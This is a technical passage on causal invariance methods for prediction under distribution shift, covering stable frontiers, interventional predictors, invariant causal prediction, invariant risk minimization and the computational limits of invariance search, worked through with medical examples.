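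Here, a fixed rule can still have the same error in every hospital. Predicting Y as x₁ includes only the drug's effect and leaves out H + N_Y, so the error is always 2. The rule fitted where c = 0 predicts 1.5x₁ and has an error of 1.5 + c²/4, which is larger than 2 once |c| exceeds about 1.41. But x₁ is not the average of Y given X₁ in any hospital, so an ordinary regression would not produce the rule of predicting x₁, whichever features it used.

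### Stable frontiers

When the graph has invariant sets, Xiang's construction finds informative ones. It starts from the Markov blanket of Y, which is larger when there are hidden causes. A variable's district is the variable itself and everything connected to it by only two-headed arrows. The Markov blanket contains the rest of Y's district, Y's children and their districts, and the parents of all these variables. Distant members of a district matter because each intermediate variable on a chain of two-headed arrows is a collider. Once a predictor uses an intermediate variable, the next variable along the chain becomes informative too.

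Conditioning on the whole blanket leaves a path from the environment to the label open exactly when every node between them is a collider. Such a path has one of two forms:

- E → X ↔ … ↔ Y
- E → X ↔ … ↔ X′ ← Y

In the shortest cases, these are E → X ↔ Y and E → X ← Y. To block the path, we have to leave out one of its colliders and all of that collider's descendants. Kühne and colleagues describe the construction in three steps:

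1. Choose at least one admissible collider on every such path. A feature is admissible if it has no ordinary arrow to either of its neighbours on the path and no directed path to Y.
2. Remove the chosen features and all their descendants.
3. Take the Markov blanket of Y in the graph that remains. Xiang calls the result a stable frontier.

The ban on directed paths to Y keeps the second step from removing causes of the label that are needed to block other paths. In the sedative example, the dose is the only feature on the path E → X₁ ↔ Y, but it has an arrow to Y, so it is not admissible. The construction stops at the first step, which is correct because no set passes the test. In the aspirin example, A is admissible. Removing it also removes chest pain, so the frontier is empty.

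Xiang shows that a set can separate the environment from the label only if every such path contains an admissible collider. Kühne and colleagues show that this condition is also sufficient. They also prove that, among predictors that use only the features left after the second step, the frontier's predictor has the lowest expected loss in every environment. If nothing is hidden, the admissible colliders are the intervened children, and the construction gives the stable blanket.

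With hidden causes, different choices in the first step can give different frontiers. Kühne and colleagues construct an example in which the graph doesn't determine which one predicts better:

- Y := N_Y
- X₁ := aY + N₁
- X₂ := δ + N₂
- X₃ := X₂ + N₃

The environment sets the shift δ. All noise terms have variance 1, and hidden causes give N₁ and N₂ a covariance of 1/2, and likewise N_Y and N₃. The paths are

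E → X₂ ↔ X₁ ← Y and E → X₂ → X₃ ↔ Y

Both features on the first path are admissible. Removing X₂ also removes its descendant X₃, which leaves the frontier {X₁}. The best prediction is then aX₁/(1 + a²), with error 1/(1 + a²). Removing X₁ instead leaves {X₂, X₃}. The difference X₃ − X₂ equals N₃, which helps predict Y because N₃ and Y share a hidden common cause. The best prediction is half of this difference, with error 3/4.

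| Strength of the effect of Y on X₁ (a) | Error with {X₁} | Error with {X₂, X₃} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The two frontiers are equally good when a is about 0.58. Both are invariant at every value of a, so the choice between them depends on the coefficients, not the graph. No invariant set contains both X₁ and X₃, but a function that cancels the shift can use both and have a lower error than either frontier.

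Xiang suggests choosing the collider farthest from Y on each path, because this usually keeps more features. In his example with the path E → X₂ ↔ X₃ ↔ X₄ ← Y, removing X₂ gives a frontier of five features and removing X₄ gives one of four. But in Kühne and colleagues' example, the collider farthest from Y is X₂, and removing it is the worse choice when a is below 0.58. It is therefore safer to fit a predictor to each frontier and compare the errors.

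### Removing arrows instead of features

Leaving out a feature discards its stable information along with the unstable part. *A Universal Hierarchy* compares three kinds of predictor, one based on conditioning, one on interventions and one on counterfactual features. They differ in how precisely they can remove the unstable arrows from a graph. The aspirin example shows how each works.

Conditioning only lets us choose which features to use. In this graph, that means using none of them, which gives an error of 2. But conditioning requires the least knowledge, because a researcher only has to know that a set of features is invariant, not why.

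Intervening on a variable deletes every arrow into it. Subbaswamy and colleagues imagine an intervention that sets each patient's aspirin use to the value in the record, regardless of what a doctor would have prescribed. This deletes E → A and H → A. Taking aspirin is then no longer evidence of smoking, but the predictor can still allow for the pain that the aspirin has relieved. Writing do(A) for the intervention, the predictor is

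P(Y | C, do(A)) ∝ P(Y) P(C | Y, A)

Computing it does not require changing any patient's treatment, because ordinary training data are enough to estimate both P(Y), the frequency of cancer, and P(C | Y, A), which describes how cancer and aspirin affect chest pain. Neither depends on the prescribing policy.

In the linear version, C + A equals Y + N_C, so adding the dose back to the pain score gives a measurement of the tumour with an error variance of 1. Since Y has a variance of 2, the resulting prediction is (2/3)(C + A). Its error is 2/3 in every hospital.

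| Predictor | Error at b = 1 | Error at b = 0 | Error at b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both features, fitted where b = 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Interventional | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The interventional predictor is almost as accurate as the unstable one in the original hospital and much more accurate than using no features. The unstable predictor is still slightly better when b is between about 0.37 and 3.63. If the records also include the carbon monoxide measurement F, the interventional predictor can use it, and its error falls to 0.6 in every hospital.

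Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their method finds a stable predictor whenever an invariant set exists, and also in some graphs where none does. One such case is when the environment affects the label directly, for example if the distribution of tumour sizes differs between hospitals in an unknown way. Their method then also intervenes on Y, which drops P(Y) from the formula and leaves only P(C | Y, A). In the linear example, the prediction becomes C + A, and its error is 1 whatever the distribution of tumour sizes.

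Stability means less here than it does for an invariant set, because the rule stays the same in every environment but its probabilities are not always correct. For a yes-or-no label, dropping P(Y) amounts to assuming that half of the patients have the disease. For the earlier test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the rule therefore gives a 90% chance of disease after every positive result. That is right at the specialist hospital, where half of the patients have the disease, but the true chance at the screening clinic is 50%.

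### What interventional predictors require

The modeller needs a graph that shows where the hidden causes are and which mechanisms can change. Even with a correct graph, it may be impossible to compute an interventional distribution from ordinary data. A distribution that can be computed from such data is called identifiable.

In the sedative example, the interventional predictor is x₁, because one extra unit of the drug adds one unit of drowsiness. Now suppose a different model leaves out severity, and each unit of the drug adds 1.5 units of drowsiness. With suitable noise, this model produces the same data in a hospital where c = 0, but its interventional predictor is 1.5x₁. Data from that hospital therefore cannot show which model is right, however many patients are included.

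One more measurement solves this. Suppose the dose affects drowsiness only through the level of the drug in the blood, M, and the records include that level:

- M := X₁ + N_M
- Y := M + H + N_Y

There is still no invariant set. Without any features, the chain E → X₁ → M → Y is open. Conditioning on the blood level M blocks this chain but opens E → X₁ ↔ Y, because M is a descendant of the dose X₁. But among patients who received the same dose, the blood level doesn't depend on how ill they are, so researchers can compare those patients to find the drug's effect and compute the interventional predictor. This predictor predicts m and has an error of 2 in every hospital. The graph is known as the front-door graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that the interventional predictor has the lowest worst-case squared error in this graph when the dosing mechanism can change arbitrarily.

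For larger graphs, the method uses an existing algorithm that decides whether an interventional distribution is identifiable and, if so, gives a formula for it. The method runs this algorithm on every subset of the features whose mechanisms don't change, because the distribution may be identifiable with a smaller set even when it isn't with the full set. Researchers can estimate each part of the formula with any kind of model, so the mechanisms don't have to be linear.

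### Counterfactual features

A counterfactual feature is the value that a feature would have had if one of its causes had been different. In the aspirin example, C + A is the pain that the patient would have had without aspirin. This value depends only on the tumour and noise, so predictions from it are stable. In this example, it gives the same predictor as the intervention.

The two approaches differ when a variable has both a stable and an unstable arrow into it. Suppose that every hospital gives smokers the same amount of extra aspirin, but hospitals differ in how much they give for arthritis. Let W be a recorded arthritis score, unrelated to smoking or cancer:

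A := H + dW + N_A

Only d varies between hospitals. Intervening on A deletes both H → A and W → A, so the error stays at 2/3. The counterfactual dose A − dW is the dose the patient would have received without arthritis. Computing it removes only the effect of W → A and leaves H + N_A, which is still evidence of smoking. Using this dose together with C + A reduces the error to 0.6 in every hospital.

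To gain this extra precision, the modeller has to know the form of the mechanism and its coefficients, including the value of d in the new hospital. The new hospital can estimate d from unlabeled records by regressing the dose on the arthritis score. This works only because arthritis is independent of smoking. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that an earlier prediction method based on counterfactuals relied on the strong assumption that mechanisms are linear, and they give this as a reason to prefer interventional distributions.

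Some counterfactual features cannot be computed for new patients. *A Universal Hierarchy* gives a graph in which Y affects a feature Z more strongly in some environments than in others, and a hidden cause affects both Y and Z. Intervening on Z would remove both connections between Y and Z. The value Z would have had at Y = 0 keeps the stable connection through the hidden cause, so Subbaswamy and colleagues prefer it. In a linear model, however, computing this value means subtracting a multiple of Y from Z. Y is unknown for a new patient, so a predictor cannot use this value directly.

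### Choosing an interventional predictor by its training error

Several interventional predictors may be identifiable in the same graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues choose the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training environments. Kühne and colleagues give a counterexample in which the chosen predictor performs worse in a new environment than a constant prediction.

Their example could describe a hormone level Y that is low (−1), normal (0) or high (1) with equal probability. X₂ records whether a doctor ordered a test, and X₁ is the result. If the doctor ordered the test, the result is positive when the level is normal or high and negative when it is low. If the doctor didn't order it, the record contains a random result. Hospitals (E) differ in whom they test, so the graph is E → X₂ ← Y, with arrows from both X₂ and Y to X₁. The stable blanket is empty, and its predictor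 is always 0.

The interventional predictor treats the decision to test as if it gave no information about the patient. It predicts −1 after a negative result, 1/2 after a positive one and 0 for untested patients. In the training hospital, doctors test three quarters of the patients with abnormal levels and one quarter of those with normal levels. One new hospital tests only patients with normal levels, and another tests nobody.

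| Predictor | Error in training | Error if only normal patients are tested | Error if nobody is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Always 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The interventional predictor easily performs best in training, so the selection rule chooses it. In the hospital that tests only normal patients, it predicts 1/2 for exactly the patients whose level is 0 and gives no information about the others. Its worst error is therefore 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the constant predictor.

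This doesn't contradict Subbaswamy and colleagues' theorems about worst-case error, which cover interventional predictors that reduce to an invariant set of features or don't depend on the variables whose mechanisms change. The prediction here depends on X₂.

Another example by Kühne and colleagues has the same graph but leads to the opposite conclusion. Let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X₂ be the laboratory that tests the patient's sample. One laboratory is always right, and the other is wrong with probability p < 1/2. Doctors' choice of laboratory varies between hospitals and may depend on Y. The interventional predictor assigns probability 1 to the first laboratory's result and 1 − p to the second's. Its mean squared error is at most p(1 − p) in every hospital. For p = 0.1, this bound is 0.09, compared with an error of 0.25 for always predicting 1/2.

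The graph alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to use the test result. In the first example, hospitals can make the result useless by not testing the patients for whom it would be informative, while in the second it is informative whichever laboratory the doctors choose. A modeller has to judge how much the mechanism could change, and low training error is no evidence about that.

### Relearning an unstable feature in the new environment

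The predictors so far use an unstable feature in a way chosen before anyone sees the new environment. Unlabeled data from that environment may make it possible to relearn how the feature relates to the label there. In the earlier flip example, unlabeled data didn't help because the colour had the same distribution everywhere. It can help when there is a second feature with a stable relationship to the label.

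Suppose that the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, and the colour matches it with probability 1 − p. Suppose also that shape and colour are independent given the label. They then agree with probability

0.75(1 − p) + 0.25p = 0.75 − 0.5p

Counting how often shape and colour agree requires no labels. If they agree in 30% of the new images, p must be 0.9, so the model should reverse its rule for colour. It would then be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone and 10% for the colour rule learned from the pooled training data. With 1,000 unlabeled images, the standard error of the estimate of p is about 0.03. If shape matched the label only 55% of the time, the standard error would be more than 0.15, so the method needs a stable feature that is reasonably accurate.

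The method also assumes that the stable feature remains as accurate as it was in training and that shape and colour are independent given the label. A hidden common cause of shape and colour would violate the second assumption. Suppose that in the new environment the colour copies the shape in half of the images and is random in the rest. Shape and colour then agree 75% of the time, and the formula gives p = 0. The model would therefore treat colour as always right, although it matches the label in only 62.5% of cases. A small sample of labeled images would reveal this error, which can't be detected from the agreement rate alone.

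## Finding invariant predictors from data, and what invariance says about causes

Researchers often don't have a causal graph they trust, but they usually know which hospital each record came from. They can use this information to search for sets of features that predict the label by the same rule in every hospital. Some researchers do this to find causes of the label, while others only want to predict it well.

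Data from a single hospital reveal little about causes. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives a standard example, the chain X → Y → W with linear mechanisms and normally distributed noise. The reversed chain X ← Y ← W and the fork X ← Y → W can produce the same distribution, so the three graphs can't be distinguished however many patients the data include. In the heart attack example, artery narrowing, muscle damage and the enzyme reading form such a chain. Extra assumptions about the noise can determine the direction of the arrows, and so can differences between hospitals.

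### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a search for the direct causes of a label that works in three steps:

1. For every subset S of the features, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that Y given S has the same distribution in every environment.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the features that belong to every set kept.

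The third step discards a lot of information in exchange for a guarantee. Let S* be the true set of direct causes and Ŝ the reported set. If the test keeps S*, then Ŝ cannot contain anything outside S*. A test at level α wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, so

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported feature is a direct cause. The method may run thousands of tests, but it needs no multiple-testing correction because the guarantee depends only on the test of S*.

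The guarantee holds if the test is valid and S* is invariant, which means that the environment doesn't act on Y and no hidden variable causes both Y and one of its parents. It doesn't require faithfulness or knowledge of which features the environment acts on. Researchers can merge hospitals without losing the guarantee, but merging can hide the differences that the method relies on.

For linear models, Peters and colleagues suggest two tests. The first fits a regression to all but one hospital, predicts the labels in the remaining hospital, and rejects the set if the errors are larger than chance would explain. It repeats this for each hospital and divides α by the number of hospitals. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals, the differences between labels and predictions, have the same mean and variance in every hospital.

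Experiments in which biologists switched off individual yeast genes show how the steps combine. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the experiments than in untreated cells, so the test rejected the empty set. Among cells with similar activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the test found no significant difference between the two groups, so the set containing only YPL273W passed. The method then reports either that gene or nothing, depending on which other sets pass.

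The linear example with two features shows when the method finds a cause. The table assumes unlimited data and no accidental cancellations. Its last column gives the set with the lowest training error among those that pass.

| What differs between hospitals | Sets that pass | Reported causes | Most predictive set that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ∅, {X₁}, {X₂}, {X₁, X₂} | None | {X₁, X₂} |
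| The analyser | ∅, {X₁} | None | {X₁} |
| Artery disease | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | X₁ | {X₁, X₂} |
| Both | {X₁} | X₁ | {X₁} |

When only the analyser differs, the method returns nothing, even though this difference makes the pooled predictor unstable. An empty result is therefore no evidence that pooling is safe.

The method reports no causes because the empty set passes the test. Gamella and Heinze-Deml prove that the empty set passes the graphical test exactly when the environment acts on nothing upstream of the label. Changes in the effects of a heart attack help rule out sets of features, but the method can report a cause only if the environment also changes the heart attack's causes.

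Researchers who can run experiments can create those changes. In Gamella and Heinze-Deml's procedure, they pick a feature, intervene on it, and repeat the search with the new data. If the empty set still passes when they compare the new data with untreated data, the feature is not upstream of the label, and they drop it. Gamella and Heinze-Deml also prove that every ancestor of the label belongs to at least half of the stable sets, so a feature that appears in fewer cannot be a cause. In the three-feature example where only the analyser shifts, the stable sets are ∅, {X₁}, {X₃} and {X₁, X₃}. The enzyme reading X₂ appears in none of them, so it is ruled out. The scan X₃ appears in half, as does the true cause X₁, so this criterion does not separate them.

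### When invariance misleads about causes

Peters and colleagues argue that a label's causes form an invariant set. An invariant set can also include effects of the label, such as the scan, so invariance alone doesn't show that a feature is a cause. Intersecting the sets that pass the invariance test removes the scan, because {X₁} passes without it.

This protection disappears if a premise fails. Suppose a hospital sends patients with high enzyme readings to a cardiac ward and the others to a general ward, and researchers treat the two wards as environments. Heart attacks are more common on the cardiac ward, even among patients with equally narrowed arteries, so the test rejects both ∅ and {X₁}. But among patients with the same reading, the ward gives no further information about the attack, because the reading alone determined the ward. The sets {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} therefore pass, and the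 method reports the enzyme reading as a cause of heart attacks.

Peters and colleagues say that researchers can split one data set into artificial environments, but only by a variable that the label does not affect, such as one recorded before the outcome.

An arrow from the environment to the label can cause the same error. Suppose one hospital treats patients faster than another, which changes average muscle damage by one unit, and a scan measures the damage with a noise variance of only 0.01. The test easily rejects ∅ and {X₁}. But because the scan is so precise, average damage among patients with the same scan result differs by less than 0.005 units between the hospitals. With 500 patients per hospital, a t-test on the residuals would miss this difference about nine times in ten, and the method would then usually report the scan as a cause.

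When the scan is less precise, the test usually rejects every set. If the premises held, the test would reject the set of direct causes with probability at most α, so rejecting every set suggests that the environment acts on the label or that there is a hidden common cause. In the earlier sedative example, the test rejects both ∅ and {X₁}.

Goddard and colleagues developed a method for yes-or-no labels whose own mechanism changes between environments. It needs a feature X_k whose average, given the label and some other features S, is the same everywhere. Let h(x, y) be that average when the other features equal x and the label is y. Then in any environment e,

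P(Y = 1 | x) = (E_e[X_k | x] − h(x, 0)) / (h(x, 1) − h(x, 0))

where E_e is the average in environment e. The training data supply h, and unlabeled data from the new hospital supply E_e[X_k | x]. Suppose that a test is positive in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it, at any age. If 34% of the 60-year-olds at a new hospital test positive, then (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80 = 30% of them have the disease, even if age affects the disease differently there. The method requires the test to behave in the same way in the new hospital, which unlabeled data cannot confirm.

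### Choosing an invariant set for prediction

An empty report is of little use for prediction. One can instead choose, from the sets that pass the invariance test, the one with the lowest prediction error. Kühne and colleagues trace this approach to Rojas-Carulla and co-authors (2018). When the analyser shifts in the three-feature example, this method chooses the stable blanket, {X₁, X₃}, while invariant causal prediction reports no features.

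Rojas-Carulla and co-authors justified using an invariant set S by showing that the predictor based on S has the lowest worst-case squared error over all distributions that share the same P(Y | X_S). Kühne and colleagues point out that this result doesn't help in choosing S, because each set has a different collection of distributions. For instance, the empty set is the best choice if only the frequency of the label stays the same.

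Magliacane and co-authors (2018) studied a related problem in which the new environment's features are available but its labels are not. They also do not assume that the graph is known, and look for independences in the data that imply that a prediction rule based on a given set of features will carry over to the new environment.

Wrongly keeping an unstable set of features after the invariance test does much less harm to invariant causal prediction than to choosing the most predictive set. Invariant causal prediction intersects the sets that pass the test, so an extra set at worst makes it report fewer causes. Choosing the most predictive set is likely to select the unstable one, because unstable features often predict well in training.

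Suppose two training hospitals have 200 patients each, and their analysers add 0.1 and −0.1. A t-test at the 5% level on the residuals of {X₁, X₂} detects the difference between hospitals only about 29% of the time. The other 71% of the time, the set passes the test and is chosen because it has the lowest training error. In a new hospital with c = 3, the error using both features is about 2.7, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 800 patients per hospital. If the shifts were 1 and −1 instead, about 20 per hospital would be enough.

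A stricter threshold rejects more feature sets, so an unstable set is less likely to pass. But in invariant causal prediction, it also weakens the guarantee, because the test rejects the true causes more often. Kühne and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as a tuning parameter when the aim is prediction.

Stabilized regression, the method of Pfister and colleagues, reduces the reliance on any single test by averaging. It fits a separate predictor f_S to each subset of features and combines them:

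f(x) = Σ_S w_S f_S(x_S)

The weights w_S add up to 1, and only sets that appear both invariant and sufficiently predictive get a positive weight. Suppose the training hospitals have almost no shift, and the test correctly keeps {X₁, X₃} but wrongly keeps {X₁, X₂, X₃} too. In a new hospital with c = 3, the error is 0.50 using {X₁, X₃} and 1.33 using all three features. Averaging the two predictors equally gives an error of 0.63, which removes most of the extra error caused by the mistake.

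Pfister and colleagues developed the method for a study of gene function in mice. The researchers fed mice from 57 inbred strains either a low-fat or a high-fat diet and took liver tissue at several ages. The data contain 315 observations of the protein levels of 3,939 genes. The label was the protein level of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol, and the diets were the environments. The method searched for genes whose relationship with Hmgcs1 was the same on both diets, and separately for genes whose relationship changed.

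The data included 16 of the 25 genes known to belong to the cholesterol pathway, counting Hmgcs1 itself. Many of the genes the method selected belonged to this pathway or an adjacent one, which is good evidence that the method finds relevant genes. It is weaker evidence about which relationships are stable, because a list of pathway genes doesn't show how each relationship depends on diet, and the study compared only two diets.

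### Invariant risk minimization

Selecting features makes little sense for images. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and co-authors introduced in 2019, learns a representation Φ(X) instead. It looks for a representation and a classifier w that together have a low training loss, under the condition that the same w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) for every e

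Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to compute, since checking the condition requires solving a separate minimisation problem for each environment. The practical version treats the whole network as one function f and multiplies its output by a number w. If f is already the best rule in an environment, a small change of w away from 1 cannot reduce the loss there, so the derivative of the loss is zero. The training objective penalises any other value:

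Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best-known test is the coloured-digits experiment from the same paper, in which the link between colour and label reverses at test and shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy. A network trained on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. A network trained with the penalty reached 70.8% and 66.9%. The penalised network must have relied mainly on shape, although its lower accuracy at test suggests that it still used colour somewhat.

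The practical penalty checks much less than the original condition does. The linear example shows how an unstable predictor can satisfy it. With squared error, the derivative for the pooled predictor in a hospital with shift c is

2(c² − v) / (2 + v)²

where v is again the variance of c across the training hospitals. If there are two equally large hospitals with shifts s and −s, then v = s², and the derivative is zero in both. The pooled predictor also has the lowest training error of any linear rule, so the method chooses it however large λ is. The original condition would rule it out, since each hospital would prefer a different intercept, but multiplying the output by w doesn't change the intercept on its own. A third hospital with c = 0 would expose the problem, because the derivative there is not zero.

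Kamath and co-authors (2021), whose two-bit version of the coloured digits is described earlier in this report, found such failures in problems as simple as those that motivated the method. They traced the failures to the difference between the practical penalty and the original condition, and showed that the penalised predictor can do worse in a new environment than one trained on the pooled data.

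Even the original condition needs many environments. Suppose k blood tests all respond to muscle damage, and each hospital shifts each test by its own amount. A weighted sum of the tests has the same total shift in m hospitals if its k weights satisfy m − 1 linear equations. If m is no larger than k, these equations always have a nonzero solution. The resulting sum looks invariant in training and usually still helps to predict the damage, but its total shift may differ in another hospital. With 10 such tests, we need at least 11 hospitals to rule out every such sum.

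Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved a similar limit for invariant risk minimization with linear models. With too few environments, a predictor that uses unstable features can satisfy the method's invariance condition and have a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) cites both critiques for the view that the method's advantage over ordinary training is unclear.

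### Two predictors that pass in training and then fail

Kühne and colleagues constructed an example in which the original condition accepts a colliding feature, however much data there is. In environment e, the cause X₁ equals 1 with probability e/10. The label Y equals 1 with probability 3/4 if X₁ = 1 and 1/4 otherwise. The feature X₂ copies Y but is wrong with probability e/10. The training environments are e = 1, 2 and 3, and the new environment is e = 8.

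| Environment | Chance that Y = 1 when X₂ = 1 | Accuracy of predicting Y = X₂ | Accuracy of predicting Y = X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 79% | 90% | 75% |
| e = 2 | 68% | 80% | 75% |
| e = 3 | 61% | 70% | 75% |
| e = 8 | 32% | 20% | 75% |

The example uses 0–1 loss, which counts wrong answers regardless of confidence. The probability that Y = 1 varies between environments, but in all three training environments it is above one half when X₂ = 1 and below one half when X₂ = 0. Predicting Y = X₂ is therefore the best rule based on X₂ in each of them. This rule meets the condition and is right 80% of the time on average, so the method selects it over the stable rule. In the new environment, its accuracy falls to 20%. Squared error or log loss would have prevented this, because the best prediction under either is the probability itself, which changes between environments.

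Their other example fails even with squared error. Let X₁ be an enzyme reading and X₂ the reading from a control sample that contains no enzyme. The analyser adds the same amount δ to both:

- Y := N_Y
- X₁ := δ + Y + N₁
- X₂ := δ + N₂

All noise terms have variance 1. Subtracting the control gives X₁ − X₂ = Y + N₁ − N₂, which no longer contains δ. The best prediction from this difference is (x₁ − x₂)/3. Its error is 2/3 in every training hospital, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. Both the prediction and its error have the same distribution everywhere, so comparing the training hospitals could not reveal a problem with this predictor.

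The new environment changes only the enzyme reading. In the version by Kühne and colleagues, X₁ becomes noise unrelated to Y or δ, and the error is 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, which is at least 1.22 and reaches 2.22 when δ = 3. A milder change can also do harm. If a hospital runs its controls on a separate analyser and the two shifts differ by Δ, the error is 2/3 + Δ²/9, which exceeds 1 when |Δ| is above about 1.73.

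A search over sets of features would have rejected {X₁}, which has a different rule in each hospital, and {X₁, X₂}, which reveals δ only imprecisely. It would have kept the sets without X₁ and always predicted 0. That is safe if the environment can change each reading separately, but it discards useful information if every hospital runs the control on the same machine as the patient's sample, which is the reason for having a control. Kühne and colleagues accept that a method based on functions of the features can be better when the possible interventions are restricted to a known class. The training data are the same whether or not the readings can change separately, so choosing between the methods requires knowledge of the laboratories.

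### Limits of invariance tests

Ni recommends separating what we could learn from the full distribution from how to estimate it and how to compute the estimate. Environments that are too similar and a search that is too slow are different problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

Even with unlimited data, a regression coefficient can be the same in two environments by coincidence. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which X₂ := sY + N₂, Y and N₂ each have variance 1, and s is 1/2 in one environment and 2 in the other. The regression coefficient of Y on X₂ is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both. X₂ would therefore pass an invariance test that compares only coefficients, although the effect of Y on X₂ is four times as large in the second environment. The residual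 variance reveals the change, since it is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, and the tests of Peters and colleagues check it. A third environment with s = 1 would also reveal the change, because the coefficient there would be 0.5.

In real data, associations that are merely close to zero can also cause problems. Ni notes that reliable recovery from finite samples often requires the relevant associations to be at least some minimum distance from zero, which is a stronger assumption than faithfulness.

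Testing invariance is also harder when the features are continuous. Shah and Peters (2020) proved a limit on tests of whether two variables are independent given a third, when all three are continuous. If such a test keeps its false alarm rate at most α for every distribution in which independence holds, it detects any particular dependence with probability at most α, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α.

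No two patients have exactly the same value of a continuous feature, so a test has to group patients with similar values, and it can't rule out that the label depends on small differences within a group. A test can be useful only if researchers make some assumption about the relationship, for example that the label changes smoothly or linearly with the features. The exact regression test of Peters and colleagues assumes a linear relationship with normally distributed errors, and their 95% guarantee holds only as far as such assumptions do. If the true relationship is curved and patients at different hospitals fall on different parts of the curve, a linear test may reject the true causes.

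### The number of possible sets

Searching every subset of d features takes 2^d tests, which is about 1.1 trillion for 40 features. A computer running a million tests per second would need 13 days for 40 features and more than 36,000 years for 60. Researchers therefore often begin by discarding features that add little to the prediction. This screening can discard features that matter only in combination with others, such as the age of the reagents in the earlier example.

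Gu and colleagues proved in 2025 that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even for linear prediction with two environments and exactly known variances and covariances, where the task is only to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. Checking a proposed set takes two regressions, but deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that people have failed to solve efficiently for decades.

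The proof translates 3SAT, a known hard problem, into a search for invariant sets. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. For any such list, the proof constructs two covariance matrices that have an invariant set exactly when the conditions can all hold. The problem stays hard when the data determine the right answer uniquely, when each feature is correlated with only a few others, and when every unstable set changes by a large amount between environments. More data would not help, since the problem is hard even when the distributions are known exactly.

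This worst-case result means that every fast method must either rely on extra assumptions or sometimes fail. It doesn't imply that the search is hard for typical medical data.

### Faster searches

In their 2024 paper, Gu and colleagues train neural networks against each other instead of going through a list of feature subsets. One network predicts the label from a subset of features that it selects. For each environment, an opposing network is trained to predict the first network's remaining errors from only those features. If it succeeds, the first network's rule is not the best one for that environment, and a penalty of γ times the opposing network's score is added to the first network's loss. With a perfect opposing network, the score is half the mean squared difference between the first network's prediction and that of the best rule for that environment.

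In the linear example, suppose two training hospitals have shifts of 1 and −1. The pooled predictor from X₁ and X₂ has an error of 2/3 at each hospital, while the best rule for that hospital has an error of 1/2. The opponent's score is half the difference, or 1/12. The predictor from X₁ alone has an error of 1 and an opponent's score of zero. With the penalty, X₁ alone is the better choice when γ is greater than 4.

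The opponent must use only the features that the predictor uses. Otherwise it could use X₂ to predict the errors of the rule based on X₁, and the stable rule would be penalized too. Gu and colleagues prove that the best solution of this contest recovers the invariant rule, even with two environments, provided that every set containing an unstable feature gives visibly different rules across environments. They search for that solution by gradient descent, relaxing the choice of features so that it can change gradually. The later hardness paper acknowledges that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it.

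That paper proposes a different compromise, which is to fit a linear regression to the pooled data with a penalty on the size of each feature's coefficient. The penalty is larger for features that make the predictions vary more between environments. The method estimates this variation by examining only small sets of features, up to a size the researcher chooses. Small sets are enough if the variables have a suitably simple structure. Otherwise, the computation required rises towards that of the full search.

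Increasing the overall penalty moves the predictor gradually from the pooled rule to the invariant one, which can help when an unstable feature still improves predictions. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels, in which the background, grass or sand, matches the animal in 95% of the images in one environment and 70% in another. Ignoring the background is best if the association reverses, but it wastes information wherever the background matches the animal in more than half the images. The right penalty strength depends on how different the new environment will be, so it cannot be determined from the data.

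*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples sets of features instead of searching for a single best set. Each feature gets a weight between 0 and 1. A diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, learns from the results of simpler selection methods which combinations of weights are plausible. The sampler then favours combinations with a low average loss and little variation in loss between environments.

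This score can select the wrong feature. The method trains a separate predictor for each environment and measures its loss in that same environment. In the linear example, each hospital's predictor from X₁ and X₂ has the right intercept for that hospital and an error of 1/2, so the loss doesn't vary between hospitals. X₁ alone has an error of 1 everywhere. The set with the unstable enzyme reading therefore scores better, however heavily the score penalises variation. Malarkkan and colleagues also steer the sampler with scores from invariant causal prediction, which do compare the rules themselves. Those scores would have to outweigh the lower loss here, and they would have the same weaknesses as the tests they are based on.

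## Whether stable predictors predict better in new environments

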